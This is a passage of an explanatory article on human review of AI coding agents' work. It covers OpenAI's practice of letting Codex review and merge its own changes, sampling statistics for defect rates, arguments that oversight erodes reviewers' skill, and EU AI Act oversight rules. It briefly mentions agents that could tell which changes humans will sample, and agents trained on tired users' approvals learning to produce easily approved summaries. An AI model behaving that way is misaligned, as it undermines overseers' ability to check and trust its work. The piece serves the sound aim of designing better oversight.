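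Osmani suggests basing the amount of review on a code change's "blast radius" (what happens if it breaks), how long the code will stay in use, and how many people need to understand it. The same ten lines might need careful reading in a payment system but hardly any in a prototype that its author will discard next week.

### Merging first and correcting later

The OpenAI team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, it had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests, or at least 670 lines per pull request. Three engineers did most of this work, averaging 3.5 pull requests each per day. An engineer reviewing all of their own pull requests would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day.

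Lopopolo reports that people may review pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews and revises until they approve. It often merges the result itself. Automatic checks enforce the structure of the code, such as which parts may depend on which others, but few checks block a merge because, in Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". If a test fails intermittently, the team often deals with it in a later run instead of holding up the change.

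A short calculation shows when that holds. Let p be the chance that a change is faulty, d the reviewer's detection rate, and H the extra cost of fixing a fault after the merge instead of before. If we count only the faults it catches, review before merging is worthwhile when

p × d × H > cost of the review, including the delay

If 2% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch half of the faults and each review takes half an hour, then review is worthwhile only when an uncaught fault would do harm equivalent to more than 50 hours of work. A fault that takes two hours to find and revert is far below that threshold, but one that wipes out a customer's records could easily exceed it.

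H is small only if somebody notices the fault soon and removing the code also removes the harm. Reverting the invoice fix won't recall invoices already sent without addresses. Reverting also gets harder as other work builds on the change. The team later grew to seven engineers. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, a fault found after ten working days would have about 245 newer changes on top of it.

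Faults can spread in the meantime, because Codex imitates whatever patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. Then they wrote down their preferences as rules and set up agents to look for violations and propose repairs. Most of these repairs can be reviewed in under a minute and are merged automatically.

The account shows that a team can work this way, but it is hard to tell how well the policy controls faults, because Lopopolo gives no figures for reverts, outages or defects and works for the company that sells Codex. The product was also fairly tolerant of faults, with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. Lopopolo acknowledges that the team doesn't know how the code's structure will hold up over several years, and that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible where agents produce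 less.

### What a random sample can reveal

Each of these policies leaves some work that nobody has examined carefully. A team can learn what that work contains by reviewing a random sample of it. Pi's maintainers could sample closed pull requests, and the OpenAI team could sample merged ones.

Suppose a share p of all changes is defective. The chance that n randomly chosen changes are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a review of n changes finds no defects, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

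(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, np is about 3, and the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Changes reviewed, all clean | Upper bound on the defect rate | Defects this allows in 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A team that reviews 300 of its 10,000 changes and finds no defects could still have about 100 defective ones. To rule out a defect rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean reviews, three times as many changes as it has made.

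A sample of 300 changes is very useful for measuring ordinary quality. If 30 of them have a fault, the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%. At half an hour each, the reviews take 150 hours, compared with 5,000 for all 10,000 changes. The precision depends almost entirely on how many changes the team reviews, so if agents double their output, another 300 reviews will give an equally good estimate. Sampling therefore keeps up with growing output more easily than the other uses of reviewers' time described here.

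Random sampling is unlikely to catch a single disastrous change. If one change in 10,000 would delete the customer database, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the team would have to review 9,500 changes. It would also have to review them before merging, since finding the change a week later would be too late. A sensible approach is to have a person review every change that touches the database and a sample of the rest.

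An agent's clean record has the same limitation. If an agent has taken 300 actions without harm, its rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 1%, even if all 300 were typical of what it will do next. That record may be enough to let it edit files without asking, but it is poor evidence for letting it delete things from a live server.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the reviewer notices every defect. If the reviewer notices only a share d, the bound becomes about 3/(n × d). After 300 clean reviews, a detection rate of 0.5 raises the upper bound from 100 to 200 defects in 10,000 changes. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers on dangerous commands, the bound would be more than 700. Reviewing code is a different task, so a team should measure d for its own reviewers with planted faults, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries.

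The sample has to be random too. If authors choose which changes to submit for review, or agents can tell which ones a person will read, the sampled changes may be better than the rest.

### Designing oversight around the person

Rationing decides what reaches a reviewer, but Mitchell and colleagues are more concerned with whether that reviewer can still judge it. In an August 2026 paper, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears away the abilities that supervision requires.

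The argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine does most of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, yet still has to take over when something unusual happens. A developer who approves an agent's work all day writes less code and knows the project less well, so becomes a worse judge of the next change.

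Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers of AI systems often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals, like training against a lenient judge, could teach agents to write more such summaries. That would make careless approval even easier.

They therefore want developers to take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Their proposals fall into six groups.

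| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Before approving, the reviewer answers a question such as what assumption the approval rests on |
| Choice of decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents it as one batch, after automatic checks |
| Monitoring of oversight | The team looks for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same |
| Training | Developers regularly do some of their work without AI |
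| Workload | Reviewers take enforced breaks and share long tasks in shifts |
| Roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving, and has no target for volume |

The last of these would have ruled out the target at the company that doubled its pull requests.

Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on lost skills comes from outside software, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. They don't test their proposals on people who supervise coding agents. Some of the proposals also have obvious drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever it measures. If a company tracks review time, for instance, a reviewer can leave the page open without reading it. Extra questions and breaks also use up review capacity.

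Those who prefer automatic checks argue that if human attention is scarce and unreliable, a team should depend on it less. Lopopolo points out that once the team has written a preference down as a rule, the rule applies to every line of code at once. A program that checks dependencies between parts of the code works as well on the thousandth change as on the first.

Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, and they propose automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgment. But they argue that better tools aren't enough, because people rarely study explanations in detail, and explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. They also reject the idea that better-aligned agents will soon make oversight unnecessary, because different users want conflicting things and an agent flexible enough to serve them all can't avoid some failures.

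The case for automatic checks seems stronger for anything a team can state precisely. Finding new rules is harder. Lopopolo's team derived its rules partly from engineers' review comments and from bugs users reported. If engineers stop reading code, they stop writing those comments, and the team has to learn from bugs, which reveal a problem only after it has reached a user. A modest amount of careful human reading, for example of a random sample, would preserve that source of rules and give developers some of the practice that Mitchell and colleagues want them to have.

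Ronacher raises a separate objection to handing review over completely, which is that people need to understand what machines produce as long as people are accountable for software and machines can't be. A check can show that a change follows the rules, but a person still has to answer for the change if the rules are wrong.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" AI systems, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system safely and remain aware of automation bias.

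Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside these rules. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it is intended for certain uses in eight listed areas. These include employment, education and critical infrastructure but not software development, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The firm adds, citing the Commission's draft guidelines, that putting a person in charge of a system doesn't change its classification.

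The provider's intended purpose matters most. According to the law firm Freshfields, under the guidelines that purpose also depends on the provider's instructions and advertising, so excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough. A company that marketed its agent for screening job applicants could therefore come under Article 14. The maker of a hiring tool written by a coding agent could too, but the duty would cover human oversight of the tool, not review of its code.

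The obligation isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed it a few days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.
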